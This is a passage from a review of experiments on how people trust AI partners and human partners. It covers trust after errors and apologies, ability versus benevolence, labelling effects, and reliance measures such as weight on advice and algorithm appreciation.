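A conversation with a language model gives people much more evidence to judge by than a statistical forecast does. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to such a model's mistakes. In the last of its four experiments, participants answered two-option reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, and participants learned the correct answer after each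 discussion. In the first four discussions, the adviser was right either every time or half the time. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

Participants adopted GPT-5's answer 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% of the time when half its answers had been wrong. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that chance could explain. The track record had a reliably larger effect for the AI than for the humans.

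This resembles the pattern that the perfect automation schema predicts. Participants also followed the AI more from the start. When they disagreed with their adviser in the first discussion, they adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. However, GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', so its early advantage may owe more to fuller arguments than to expectations about machines. The researchers also did not label the advisers as human or AI, although 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI.

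The large fall was also mostly justified, because an adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions is no better than a coin flip. The errors removed most of the AI's initial advantage over the human, but people who had seen GPT-5 perform at that level still followed it at least as often as they followed an equally unreliable human.

An error can have this effect only if people find out about it. In an earlier experiment, Jones and colleagues did not tell some participants the correct answers. These participants later adopted 48% of the answers given by an assistant that had always been wrong, and 38% of those given by one that had always been right. Chance could explain the difference, and there was no sign that participants had learned which assistant to believe.

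#### A mistake, an apology and a second chance

Guo's experiment tracked how trust changed after a mistake and an attempt to repair it. Forty people aged 18 to 27 built figures from coloured blocks by following a teammate's spoken instructions. Half had a human teammate who worked for the researcher, and half had Navel, a robot with human-like features. The human teammate paused before answering and took questions only at set points, because the robot had to do both.

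The first round went well. In the second, the teammate left a block out of its instructions, then admitted that this was its fault. Before the third round, it apologised, explained the error and promised to be more careful, and its final instructions were correct. After each round, participants used a questionnaire to rate the teammate's competence, its benevolence (whether it cared about their wellbeing) and their willingness to depend on it. Overall trust is the average of these three ratings.

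| Average rating | Teammate | After a good round | After the mistake | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | Human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| | Robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to depend | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
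| | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

The human lost more trust than the robot, the opposite of what Guo had predicted. In the thesis's statistical model, overall trust fell by 1.29 points for the human and 0.34 for the robot, a difference small enough that trust in the robot may not have fallen at all.

Competence ratings, the most relevant to the perfect automation schema, began almost level for the two teammates and fell by similar amounts, 1.98 points for the human and 1.80 for the robot. Nearly half of the difference in overall trust instead arose because participants rated the robot as more caring after its mistake than before, by 1.17 points. The other large part came from willingness to depend, which fell by 1.71 points for the human and 0.39 for the robot.

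The timing of the questionnaire may explain the odd finding that the robot seemed kinder after making a mistake. Participants answered after their teammate had taken the blame, so their ratings reflect the admission as well as the mistake. One participant wrote that the robot "wanted to shoulder the blame". People may have expected a human to admit a mistake and been pleasantly surprised when the robot did. The robot's benevolence score also started very low and might have risen with familiarity anyway. A comparison group whose teammate made no mistake would have shown how much the score rose with familiarity alone.

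Guo reports very strong evidence that, after repair, willingness to depend on the robot recovered less than willingness to depend on the human, rising 0.60 points compared with 1.33. But willingness to depend on the human had fallen much further. It regained about 78% of that loss, while willingness to depend on the robot ended slightly above where it started. Perceived competence recovered by a similar share for both, 82% of the loss for the human and 79% for the robot.

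That recovery suggests that participants did not believe the robot was broken. In the worked example, one correct answer after the error raises the AI only from 67% to about 71%, whereas Guo's participants restored most of the robot's competence rating after a single good round. The apology and explanation may have persuaded them that the mistake was a slip, but every participant received both, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the good round. Some participants tried to work out what kind of error they had seen. They asked the robot how it had missed a block, and one doubted that it understood what had gone wrong. People with a human teammate were more likely to tease their teammate.

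With 20 people per group, the estimates are imprecise. The participants and some of the people who played the human teammate came from the researcher's extended personal network, which may have raised the human's starting score. Assignment to groups depended partly on who was available, so it was not fully random.

#### Misunderstandings with an AI colleague

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence*, studied vague and incomplete messages rather than wrong answers. They analysed data from 126 people who planned and wrote a popular astronomy column with a partner. Some worked with the language model DeepSeek, which followed a script, and others with a trained person posing as another participant. Every participant received both an incomplete message, such as a reply to only part of a plan, and a vague one, such as "This option still needs consideration".

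The researchers report that vague messages damaged trust slightly more when the partner was an AI. The effect was tiny (*d* = 0.10) and barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.044). Overall, trust in AI and human partners did not differ reliably.

Even this small effect is doubtful. Participants rated their trust only once, after they had met both kinds of problem, so the rating cannot show which one lowered it. The paper is also inconsistent about the cause, which is the AI's omissions in the abstract but vague messages in the results. No group worked without misunderstandings, so the experiment cannot show how much trust either partner lost.

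#### When the expert fails and the AI does not

Another experiment appears to show the reverse, that errors count more against the human. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine they were patients and watch a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The technician made either two errors or none. In some versions an AI checked the work, either automatically or when the technician asked, and in others the technician used a reference book. The technician corrected every error, so the scan always succeeded. The researchers combined these results with data from 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising.

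In the combined data, errors lowered the expert's overall trust rating from about 79 to 68 out of 100. Among the 219 people who saw a version with an AI, errors reliably reduced the expert's trustworthiness rating (*F* = 10.39, *p* = 0.001) but had no detectable effect on the AI's (*F* = 0.02, *p* = 0.884). *F* compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, so a value near zero means the groups barely differed.

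But the AI in this study never made a mistake, so the study doesn't show how people would have reacted if it had. It found the expert's errors, which gave observers no reason to think less of it. In the medical study, people even rated the AI as slightly more trustworthy when the technician had erred (5.36 against 5.14 with automatic checks), perhaps because it had then been useful, though this difference could be chance. Kim and colleagues also did not test whether the expert's loss was reliably larger than the AI's. Their result is evidence that people hold the partner who erred responsible, even when the work turns out well.

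### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from studies that did not measure how much trust people lost in a partner after that partner's own errors. Kim and colleagues tested whether one partner's errors affect trust in the other, and Chen and Zhang did not measure trust before the misunderstandings. The remaining conflict is between Jones and colleagues, who found that people lost more trust in the AI than in the human advisers, and Guo, who found that people lost less trust in the robot than in the human teammate.

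In both experiments, errors lowered people's willingness to depend more for the partner they initially preferred, which brought the two partners close together. GPT-5 began well ahead of the human advisers, but after a record of being wrong half the time, people followed GPT-5 55% of the time and the humans 45%. Navel began well behind the human teammate, but after one mistake, willingness to depend was 4.34 for Navel and 4.35 for the human. The size of the drop may therefore depend less on whether the partner is a machine than on how willing people were to depend on it beforehand. Two experiments with different tasks and measures are not enough to establish this, but it would explain why researchers keep finding opposite results.

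The starting points probably depended on what each machine was like to work with. GPT-5 gave fluent answers to questions about science and probability. Navel was slow, sometimes failed to recognise speech and needed each question in one unbroken sentence. People can see a robot's limitations before its first mistake, and they may lower their expectations as a result.

None of the three accounts fits every measure. Competence ratings for Guo's robot started at the same level as those for the human teammate and fell by the same amount, as the social-actors account predicts, but the ratings of willingness to depend on the robot fit the account of distrust from the start. GPT-5's results look more like the perfect automation schema. Zhou and colleagues found lower average competence ratings for AI partners, which also counts against a general expectation of perfection, although people gave many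 of those ratings after they had seen the partner at work. Expectations seem to vary with the machine and the task, and people can expect a machine to be skilled without wanting to rely on it.

Algorithm aversion is harder to reconcile with this pattern, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose the human who had done worse than the algorithm, rather than just rating the algorithm no better than the human. They had to pick between the two forecasters, whereas participants in the newer experiments judged a single partner. GPT-5 and Navel could also discuss the task, unlike the algorithm. No experiment described here varies these features one at a time.

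### After longer experience

Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AI-teaming*, a review of research on human–AI teams, that trust in AI teammates tends to decline over time because people overestimate them at first, while trust in human teams grows. This fits the perfect automation schema. But they also report that teams generally trust new human members more than new AI members, which fits distrust from the start. Both findings can be true if people overrate what an AI can do but hesitate to depend on it. The review mentions one exception, a chess task in which people trusted an AI's suggestions more than a human's. Chess programs are known to play better than people, so the high expectations were justified in that case.

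Long experience with an AI also shapes what people expect of it in a new task. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the simulated AI had a different accuracy in each of its three tasks, so its record at grammar was a poor guide to how well it would plan a trip. People still carried their opinions from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

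People can carry their opinion of one AI system over to others. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Manoli and colleagues in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more wary of AI systems in general. Harmful behaviour by one human had a smaller effect on how wary people were of other humans. People may therefore already have an opinion of a new AI partner, based on how other systems have behaved.

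## Trust in an AI teammate compared with a human one

In Guo's experiment, people rated the robot almost as competent as the human teammate after a good first round, but they were much less willing to depend on it. Competence is only one reason to trust a partner, and people may think an AI lacks the others.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, distinguished trust from trustworthiness, which consists of three qualities that encourage people to trust. Ability is competence in a particular area, benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who is trusting, and integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. People also vary in their general propensity to trust, so two colleagues who agree about a partner's qualities may still trust that partner to different degrees.

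Perceived competence corresponds to ability, and perceived warmth is close to benevolence. People can rate a partner highly on one and still not trust that partner. Someone buying a house may think the seller's agent is a brilliant negotiator and therefore refuse to say how much they can afford. People also confide in friends whose advice is usually poor, because the danger in sharing a secret is that the friend will repeat it, and loyalty protects against that better than skill does.

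Researchers also distinguish cognitive trust, which rests on evidence that a partner is capable and reliable, from affective trust, which rests on emotional ties and the belief that the partner cares. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI!*, measured both with statements from a standard questionnaire. One cognitive statement is that colleagues' track records give no reason to doubt their competence. One affective statement is that the respondent can talk freely about difficulties and knows that colleagues will want to listen. Someone who thinks an AI doesn't want anything would have to disagree with the affective statement, even if they would happily tell the AI about their difficulties. A gap in affective trust may therefore partly reflect beliefs about what machines are.

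### An imagined colleague, pairs and teams of three

Georganta and Ulfert asked 127 people, mostly students, to imagine that they were the marketing expert in a five-person team organising an author's book tour. In the scenario, the team's data analyst left and Dawn took over. Dawn was an AI for 59 participants and a person for the other 68. Both groups read nearly the same profile, in which Dawn had won an award for data analysis and earned praise from former colleagues for reliable work.

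Participants rated the AI less trustworthy than the human (3.75 against 4.02 out of 5) and reported less affective trust in it (3.58 against 4.02). Cognitive trust was almost identical (4.24 against 4.28). The researchers suggest that people judged Dawn's competence from the profile, which was equally impressive in both versions.

They also found no difference in "trust behaviours", but their measure of these was weak. Participants chose how the team should share out its tasks and how it should respond to a change in the tour. Wanting a supervisor to assign the tasks counted as low trust, and preferring a joint decision counted as high trust. These choices reflect views about how a team should be run more than willingness to depend on Dawn. Scores averaged only 0.58 out of 4 and were essentially unrelated to every trust rating, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.12. Participants also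 took no real risk, because the team did not exist.

A second paper, *Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024), studied people who did work together. In the first of its two experiments, 247 pairs of students designed a fitness app by text chat, once for students and once for people over 65. One member was the designer and the other the software developer. Each had information that the other lacked, so they had to share it to choose the best features. In some pairs, the developer was presented as an AI but was really another participant. All developers practised the same writing rules, which included sticking to facts and avoiding emotion, so that human developers and supposed AIs would write similarly.

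The second experiment used the same task with 106 teams of three. The third member was a marketing expert, and again only the developer could be an AI. The table shows how much the human teammates trusted the developer in these two experiments, and how much participants trusted Dawn in the first.

| Average trust (1 to 5) | Imagined colleague | Pairs | Teams of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust: AI | 4.24 | 3.95 | 3.93 |
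| Cognitive trust: human | 4.28 | 4.25 | 3.95 |
| Affective trust: AI | 3.58 | 3.40 | 3.21 |
| Affective trust: human | 4.02 | 3.51 | 3.44 |

Trust in the pairs followed the opposite pattern to trust in the imagined colleague. Designers had reliably less cognitive trust in an AI developer than in a human one, but the small gap in affective trust could be due to chance. In the teams of three, neither gap was statistically reliable, and trust in the team as a whole did not differ. The AI label had no detectable effect on team performance in either experiment.

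### Possible reasons for the pattern

Perhaps people trust a colleague they have only read about differently from one they have worked with. An impressive profile may be enough to convince them that Dawn is competent, whereas a designer has to judge the developer from at most 44 minutes of chat and may be stricter with an AI. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that people may expect more of an AI at the start and then feel let down, but they did not ask participants what they had expected, so this remains a guess.

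Group size is another possible explanation. Georganta and Ulfert argue that someone whose only teammate is an AI may struggle to feel part of a team, and that a second human makes this easier. Designers paired with an AI identified less with their team than those paired with a human (4.66 against 5.23 on a seven-point scale), while in teams of three there was almost no gap (5.30 against 5.28). However, the researchers ran the two experiments separately and recruited some of the larger teams at a second university. To test the effect of group size, they would have to assign people at random to pairs or teams of three.

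The simplest explanation is that the studies were too small to show a consistent pattern. The gap in cognitive trust between the pairs with and without an AI was about 0.37 standard deviations. If the true gap had been equally large in the teams of three, that experiment would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting it. Georganta and Ulfert chose 106 teams to test whether the AI label affected trust in one member and, through it, trust in the whole team. They calculated that number from earlier findings about trust, not from the likely size of the label's effect.

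In the teams of three, affective trust was 0.23 points higher for the human than for the AI, twice the gap in the pairs. The 95% interval runs from about 0.50 points in the human's favour to 0.04 in the AI's, so the experiment cannot rule out a gap as large as the one for Dawn. The finding on Dawn's cognitive trust is also imprecise, with an interval from 0.28 points in the human's favour to 0.20 in the AI's.

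Averaged across the three studies, with more weight on the more precise ones, affective trust was about 0.27 standard deviations higher for human teammates than for AI ones (interval 0.09 to 0.45), and cognitive trust was about 0.21 higher (0.03 to 0.39). Three studies of this size would often differ this much by chance (*p* = 0.13 for affective trust and 0.20 for cognitive trust), so the data fit a small deficit for AI in both kinds of trust at least as well as they fit a gap that reverses between settings. The average gap is somewhat larger than the pooled gap in subjective trust that Zhou and colleagues found.

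The paper on real teams is also inconsistent about affective trust. Its direct comparison shows no reliable gap between the pairs, but the interval in its table of correlations excludes zero, which implies that designers had less affective trust in the AI. If the table is right, the three studies agree even more closely.

#### The person behind the AI

In each pair, the person playing the developer knew that their partner, the designer, was human. Surprisingly, developers who were playing an AI trusted the designer less than developers who were playing a human did. Their cognitive trust was 3.92 compared with 4.17, and their affective trust was 3.29 compared with 3.59. They also saw the designer as less similar to themselves.

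Distrust of machines cannot explain this, because these participants were not judging a machine. Designers may have written more curtly to a supposed AI, and their partners may have noticed. Alternatively, pretending to be an AI may make people feel like outsiders. If they then wrote more mechanically or put less into the conversation, designers would have had a reason to trust them less that was unrelated to the designers' views on AI. The gap among designers may therefore reflect both the label and a changed conversation. The researchers saved the chats and could compare messages between the two conditions, but they report using them only to check that people had followed the rules and talked enough.

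In the teams of three, people who played the AI did not rate their teammates reliably lower, so the gap disappeared on both sides. This would happen if something in one-to-one conversation caused the gap, but a smaller experiment might also find the same result by chance.

Georganta and Ulfert's explanation for the pairs is that the AI label reduced trust by making the developer seem less trustworthy. In their statistical model, the label lowered perceived trustworthiness by 0.19 points, and each point of trustworthiness raised trust by 0.69, so the effect through this route is −0.19 × 0.69 = −0.13 points, with an interval that only just excludes zero (−0.261 to −0.004). This is again inconsistent with the table of correlations, where the label and perceived trustworthiness are almost unrelated (0.01). The label did not detectably change perceived similarity, so similarity did not explain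 the gap in trust.

### Whether the AI is on your side

If benevolence matters as well as ability, people may trust an AI less because they doubt its intentions. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* tested this with 400 Americans, a sample representative in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. They played one round of a trust game, in which the sender has 10 tokens and can give any number of them to another player. The experimenter triples the gift, and the receiver decides how much to send back. If the sender gives *x* tokens and the receiver returns a share *r* of the tripled amount, the sender ends up with:

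10 − *x* + 3*rx* = 10 + *x*(3*r* − 1)

The giver gains only if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled amount. A purely selfish receiver would return nothing, so the number of tokens given measures behavioural trust.

Before playing, each participant read a short description of the receiver. The receiver was described as either a human or an AI agent, and as either a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them". The description also gave the receiver's skill at the game as either 1 or 10 out of 10. These three features varied independently, which gave eight combinations.

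They expected warmth to matter more for humans and competence to matter more for AI. Instead, warmth mattered more for the AI.

| Average tokens given (0 to 10) | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wants what is best for the participant | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| Wants what is best for itself | 4.85 | 3.47 |

Participants gave the well-meaning AI as much as the well-meaning human. They gave the selfish AI 1.38 tokens less than the selfish human, which explains why AI received less on average (4.89 tokens against 5.58). Competence had a smaller effect, raising the average gift from 4.89 to 5.56 tokens. There was no reliable sign that competence mattered more for one kind of receiver than for the other.

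The experiment supports the claim that people react more strongly to selfishness in an AI than in a human. This is narrower than the paper's title, which suggests that people trust AI less because it seems cold. The researchers told every participant the receiver's intentions, so the experiment doesn't show what people assume about an AI by default. They also did not report whether the selfish AI seemed colder than the selfish human, or test whether warmth ratings accounted for the gap in gifts. If the two seemed equally cold, something other than perceived warmth must explain why people gave the AI less.

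The researchers suspect that people fear AI that pursues its own goals. A more ordinary explanation is that people expect even a selfish human to return something out of fairness or embarrassment, but don't expect this of a selfish AI. Asking participants how much they thought the receiver would return could help distinguish between these explanations.

The estimate of warmth's extra effect for the AI is also imprecise. Warmth raised gifts to the AI by 2.85 tokens and gifts to the human by 1.46, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 2.7 tokens. Each token was worth a penny, so participants risked 10p at most.

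Participants gave more tokens to receivers described as skilled, and this did not depend on whether the receiver was selfish. The description of competence was odd for this game, because a receiver needs no skill to send tokens back, and a highly skilled opponent should, if anything, be better at keeping them, like the seller's agent. Participants may have treated "10/10" as a general sign of quality without working out whom the skill would benefit.

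### Accepting an AI newcomer

Another set of experiments found that competence matters more than warmth. In *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues (2023) first asked 536 people online to think of a team they had worked in and imagine an AI joining it. Each person watched a video of one of eight AIs, including the question-answering system IBM Watson, the social robot Pepper and robots from the films *Interstellar* and *Star Wars*. The researchers made two of the videos themselves, one with an AI called Vero, which said a certain motion meant it was listening, and one with an AI called Rove, which said the same kind of motion meant the conversation was not worth its computing power.

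In the second experiment, 185 people in groups of two or three solved problems and did creative tasks over Zoom, first by themselves and then with Vero. A hidden human operator played Vero, mostly from a script. The researchers had excluded 23 people who suspected this, most of them from the condition that let the operator improvise.

Participants in both experiments rated the AI's warmth and competence. They also reported whether the team would change or had changed how it worked, whether the AI had useful expertise, and whether they accepted it as a teammate. The figures below show how many standard deviations higher each response was when the warmth or competence rating was one standard deviation higher and the other rating stayed the same.

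| Response to the AI | Warmth, online | Competence, online | Warmth, real teams | Competence, real teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how the team works | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Seeing its expertise as useful | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Accepting it as a teammate | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Competence predicted acceptance more strongly than warmth did, especially in the real teams. In earlier research, people preferred to work with a "lovable fool" rather than a "competent jerk", and Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that this preference may be reversed for AI.

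The result is partly due to overlap between the questions and competence. In the real teams, two of the three acceptance questions were about how confident participants were in the teammate's ability to complete tasks and how much it helped the team reach its goals. Someone who rates an AI as competent will almost automatically rate it highly on both. The online acceptance questions covered whether the AI would be a good teammate and whether the person would enjoy working with it, and the two figures were much closer (0.35 and 0.45). The questions about expertise also overlap with competence in both experiments.

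The experiments also had no human newcomer, so they cannot show that competence matters more for an AI than for a person. They show only that competence predicted these responses to an AI better than warmth did. The researchers did not assign the ratings at random, so accepting Vero may have led people to rate it as more competent.

The trust game and the newcomer experiments differ most in the risk participants faced. In the trust game, the main risk was that the receiver would keep the money, and participants could judge how likely that was from the description of the receiver's warmth. In the problem-solving team, the risk was that the AI, Vero, would contribute nothing useful, and participants didn't have much reason to think it was working against them. Mayer and colleagues' model is consistent with both results, since ability and benevolence protect against different risks. People may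 care most about whichever quality protects them in the task at hand, whether their partner is an AI or a human.

### When people have to guess who the partner is

In two other experiments, the researchers withheld the label, so participants had to guess whether their partner was an AI.

In *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents*, Knorr, Bremer and colleagues (2025) used a mirror game in virtual reality. Each of 38 people stood opposite an avatar and tried to move one arm in time with it, by leading, following or improvising together. Another participant controlled the avatar in half of the 18 rounds, and a program trained on recordings of human movement controlled it in the other half. The avatars looked alike, so participants could tell the program from a person only by how it moved. After each round, they guessed who their partner had been and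 rated how much sympathy and synchrony they had felt.

Participants correctly guessed whether their partner was a human or a program about 74% of the time. They felt less sympathy for a human they took for a program, and more for a program they took for a human. Their sense of moving in sync with their partner did not depend on whether they believed it was human.

The computer assigned each participant's actual partner at random, but participants guessed for themselves whether that partner was human. Sympathy for a partner may therefore have led to the guess that it was human, rather than resulted from it. Smooth movement could also have produced both the sympathy and the guess, although felt synchrony should then probably have been associated with the guess too. Sympathy is also closer to affective trust than to a willingness to take risks.

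Tulk Jesso, Kennedy and Wiese (2020), in *Behavioral Cues of Humanness in Complex Environments*, measured trust directly and found the opposite pattern. Sixty-six students played the survival game *Don't Starve Together* for 30 minutes with a partner they could not talk to. Partners could share food, hunt together or attack each other. A third played with another student, a third with a simple AI that followed fixed rules, and a third with a "social" AI that chose whether to cooperate or compete based on how the student treated it.

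Students were poor at telling these partners apart. They judged 45% of the humans, 32% of the social AIs and 23% of the simple AIs to be human. Their trust depended on the partner's actual identity (*p* = 0.045) but not detectably on whether they thought the partner was human (*p* = 0.633). They trusted the social AI less (2.4 on average) than the human (4.1). The paper describes the trust scale as having ten points in one place and seven in another.

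The social AI's behaviour is the likely reason. Seven of the 22 students who played with it called it random or unpredictable, and one complained that it attacked for no reason. Nobody described the human or the simple AI this way. Students could distrust an unpredictable partner whether they thought it was a machine or a person, so the result is better evidence about this program than about AI in general.

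The experiment is weak evidence that belief has no effect. Only 22 students thought their partner was human, so comparing them with the other 44 would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. As in the mirror game, the researchers did not assign beliefs. The assignment to partners was not fully random either, because the researchers collected most of the data on the social AI months after the rest and moved students to one of the AI groups when their human partner did not turn up.

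The two experiments measured different things, so both results could be right. Liking may depend on whether people think their partner is a human or an AI, while trust may depend more on what the partner has done, particularly if it has attacked them. But that belief can also affect trust. When Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did randomly assign what people were told about their partner in the prisoner's dilemma, both the label and the partner's behaviour changed how much people cooperated.

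## Relying on a partner's decisions

Reliance, or acting on a partner's decision or advice, does not always match the trust people report. A baggage screener who distrusts an AI may still open every bag it flags, because checking each image again would take too long. Another screener may trust the AI completely but not need it when a weapon is obvious.

Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, found that teachers were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh decision when they believed it came from an AI than when they believed it came from a person, even though they said they distrusted AI. From a questionnaire alone, researchers would have expected teachers to be less likely to accept such decisions from an AI.

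### Acceptance rates and weight on advice

When a decision has only a few possible answers, such as "safe" or "search" for a bag at a security checkpoint, researchers usually report the acceptance rate, which is the share of the partner's decisions that the person adopts. This rate can overstate reliance because it includes cases where the person would have made the same decision alone, such as when a screener would have searched the bag anyway.

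A judge–adviser design avoids the problem by having participants answer, see the advice and then answer again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used this design for yes-or-no predictions about people described in short profiles. Participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then predicted and rated their confidence again. Researchers can use such data to count how often people switched when their first answer differed from the advice. They can also use the confidence ratings to detect when advice strengthened an opinion without changing it.

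For numerical estimates, the usual measure is weight on advice:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose you guess that a jar holds 100 sweets, your partner says 160 and you settle on 130. The weight is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.5, so you moved halfway towards the advice. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0 and someone who adopts it scores 1. The measure is undefined if the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is then 0. Logg and colleagues also assign 0 to the few people who move away from the advice and 1 to the few who overshoot it. A mean of 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway, or from half the people ignoring the advice and the other half adopting it.

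People may give little weight to an AI's advice without distrusting AI, because they also tend to underweight advice from other people. If two people are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, each would do best to average their estimates, giving the other's advice a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues note that people typically move only 30–35% of the way towards another person's advice. Researchers therefore need a human adviser for comparison.

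### Chess puzzles and truss design

Zhang, Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2023) made such a comparison in *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*. The teammate was always an AI, but the researchers sometimes told participants it was human. They used both a high-performing and a low-performing AI.

The team's work covers chess puzzles and the design of trusses, which are frameworks of connected bars like those that support many roofs and bridges. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* describes a related experiment with a similar design task, in which participants consider an AI's suggestion and then choose the next change to the design, aiming for a truss that is strong for its weight.

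Participants accepted the teammate's decisions more often when they knew it was an AI than when they thought it was human. The teammate's ability significantly affected how well the pair performed, but whether it was labelled AI or human did not. Participants' own expertise also considerably influenced how they cooperated.

Although participants accepted AI more across the experiment as a whole, they rated the low-performing teammate as more competent and more helpful when they believed it was human. The comparison is not exact, because these ratings concern only the weaker teammate. Still, it is difficult to explain the higher acceptance just by saying that people thought the AI was better.

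One possible reason is that chess programs have a reputation for playing well, which may lead people to defer to an AI partner even when it seems poor. That would not explain the same pattern in truss design, where few people know of any such reputation. People may also feel freer to argue with a human's choice, or enjoy competing with another person. The experiments did not test these explanations.

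### Why more acceptance may not improve results

People accepted more of the AI's decisions, but the results did not detectably change. Simple arithmetic shows why this can easily happen.

Suppose you answer yes-or-no questions and are right 70% of the time. Your partner is right 80% of the time, and your errors are independent of each other. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Partner right | Partner wrong |
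|---|---|---|
| You right | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 |
| You wrong | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 |

If both of you are right or both are wrong, you have given the same answer, so accepting your partner's answer changes nothing. You disagree on the other 38% of questions (0.14 + 0.24). Let *a* be the share of these disagreements in which you adopt your partner's answer, and suppose you do so equally often whether your partner is right or wrong. Your final accuracy is then:

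0.56 + 0.24*a* + 0.14(1 − *a*) = 0.70 + 0.10*a*

If the acceptance rate *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, accuracy rises only from 75% to 76%. An experiment would need about 29,000 answers under each label (for example, 580 people answering 50 questions each) to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled were much smaller on average.

The 0.10 in the formula is the gap between your partner's accuracy and yours. If your partner were no more accurate than you, accepting more of their answers would not improve your accuracy, and if they were right only 60% of the time, it would lower your accuracy by the same small amount. Zhang and colleagues used both a strong and a weak AI. If the weak AI was worse at the task than the participants, accepting more answers may have helped with the strong AI and hurt with the weak one, leaving little effect on average.

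The formula also holds if you and your partner tend to make the same mistakes. You would then disagree less often, but the 0.24 and the 0.14 would shrink by the same amount, so their difference would still be 0.10.

The accuracy gained from a higher acceptance rate depends on how researchers count acceptance, though. You and your partner would independently give the same answer to 62% of the questions. If researchers count every final answer that matches the partner's as acceptance, the acceptance rate is 0.62 + 0.38*a*. For this rate to rise by ten points, *a* must rise by about 26 points, which adds 2.6 points of accuracy.

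Your accuracy can depend more on which of your partner's answers you accept than on how many. Suppose you adopt your partner's answer in 60% of the disagreements where they are right and 40% of those where they are wrong. Your accuracy is then 78.8%, compared with 75% if you adopt half of each, even though your overall acceptance rate in disagreements is less than three points higher. If you instead adopt half of their correct answers and 60% of their wrong ones, as someone who believes an AI too readily might, your accuracy falls to 73.6%.

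### Algorithm appreciation

Like Zhang and colleagues, Logg and colleagues had found earlier, in 2019, that people rely more on a machine, and they called this tendency "algorithm appreciation". In most of Logg's experiments, participants made a numerical estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. The advice was the average of many earlier participants' answers, so the researchers could truthfully describe the same number as coming from people or from an algorithm.

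| Task | Participants | Weight on "human" advice | Weight on "algorithm" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guessing weight, with a single person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The gap was similar across the tasks, even for romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues showed the attraction task to 119 academics, mostly recruited through a society for research on judgement and decision making, and asked them to predict the results. On average, the academics predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight, but participants gave it about 0.11 less.

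People also preferred the algorithm when they had to choose. In one experiment, 75% chose advice from an algorithm over advice from another participant. In another, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, and 88% picked a statistical model over another participant. Only 66% picked the model over themselves. This experiment described the model as "sophisticated" and the work of "thoughtful analysts" but did not praise the other participant, so the 88% does not measure the effect of the "model" label alone.

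The preference for the algorithm was still weaker than it should have been. Logg and colleagues told another 671 people that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 people. An average of 314 guesses is far more reliable than a single guess, so participants should have adopted the algorithm's advice almost completely. They gave it a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for the single person's advice. By the researchers' standard, these weights were 0.66 too low for the algorithm and 0.26 too low for the person, so participants made worse use of the algorithm's advice even though they relied on it more.

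#### When the extra reliance helped

In the first weight-guessing experiment, the advice was 163 pounds and the correct answer was 164, so the further people moved towards the advice, the more of their error they removed. Someone who moved 30% of the way (a weight of 0.30) kept about 70% of their original error, while someone who moved 45% of the way (0.45) kept about 55%.

Giving advice more weight helps much less if the adviser is only as accurate as the person. If their errors are unrelated and of the same typical size, giving the advice a weight *w* leaves a typical error of √[(1 − *w*)² + *w*²] times the person's original error. Raising the weight from 0.30 to 0.45 lowers this factor from 0.76 to 0.71, a reduction of about 7%. As with yes-or-no questions, extra reliance makes a large difference only when the partner is much better or much worse than the person.

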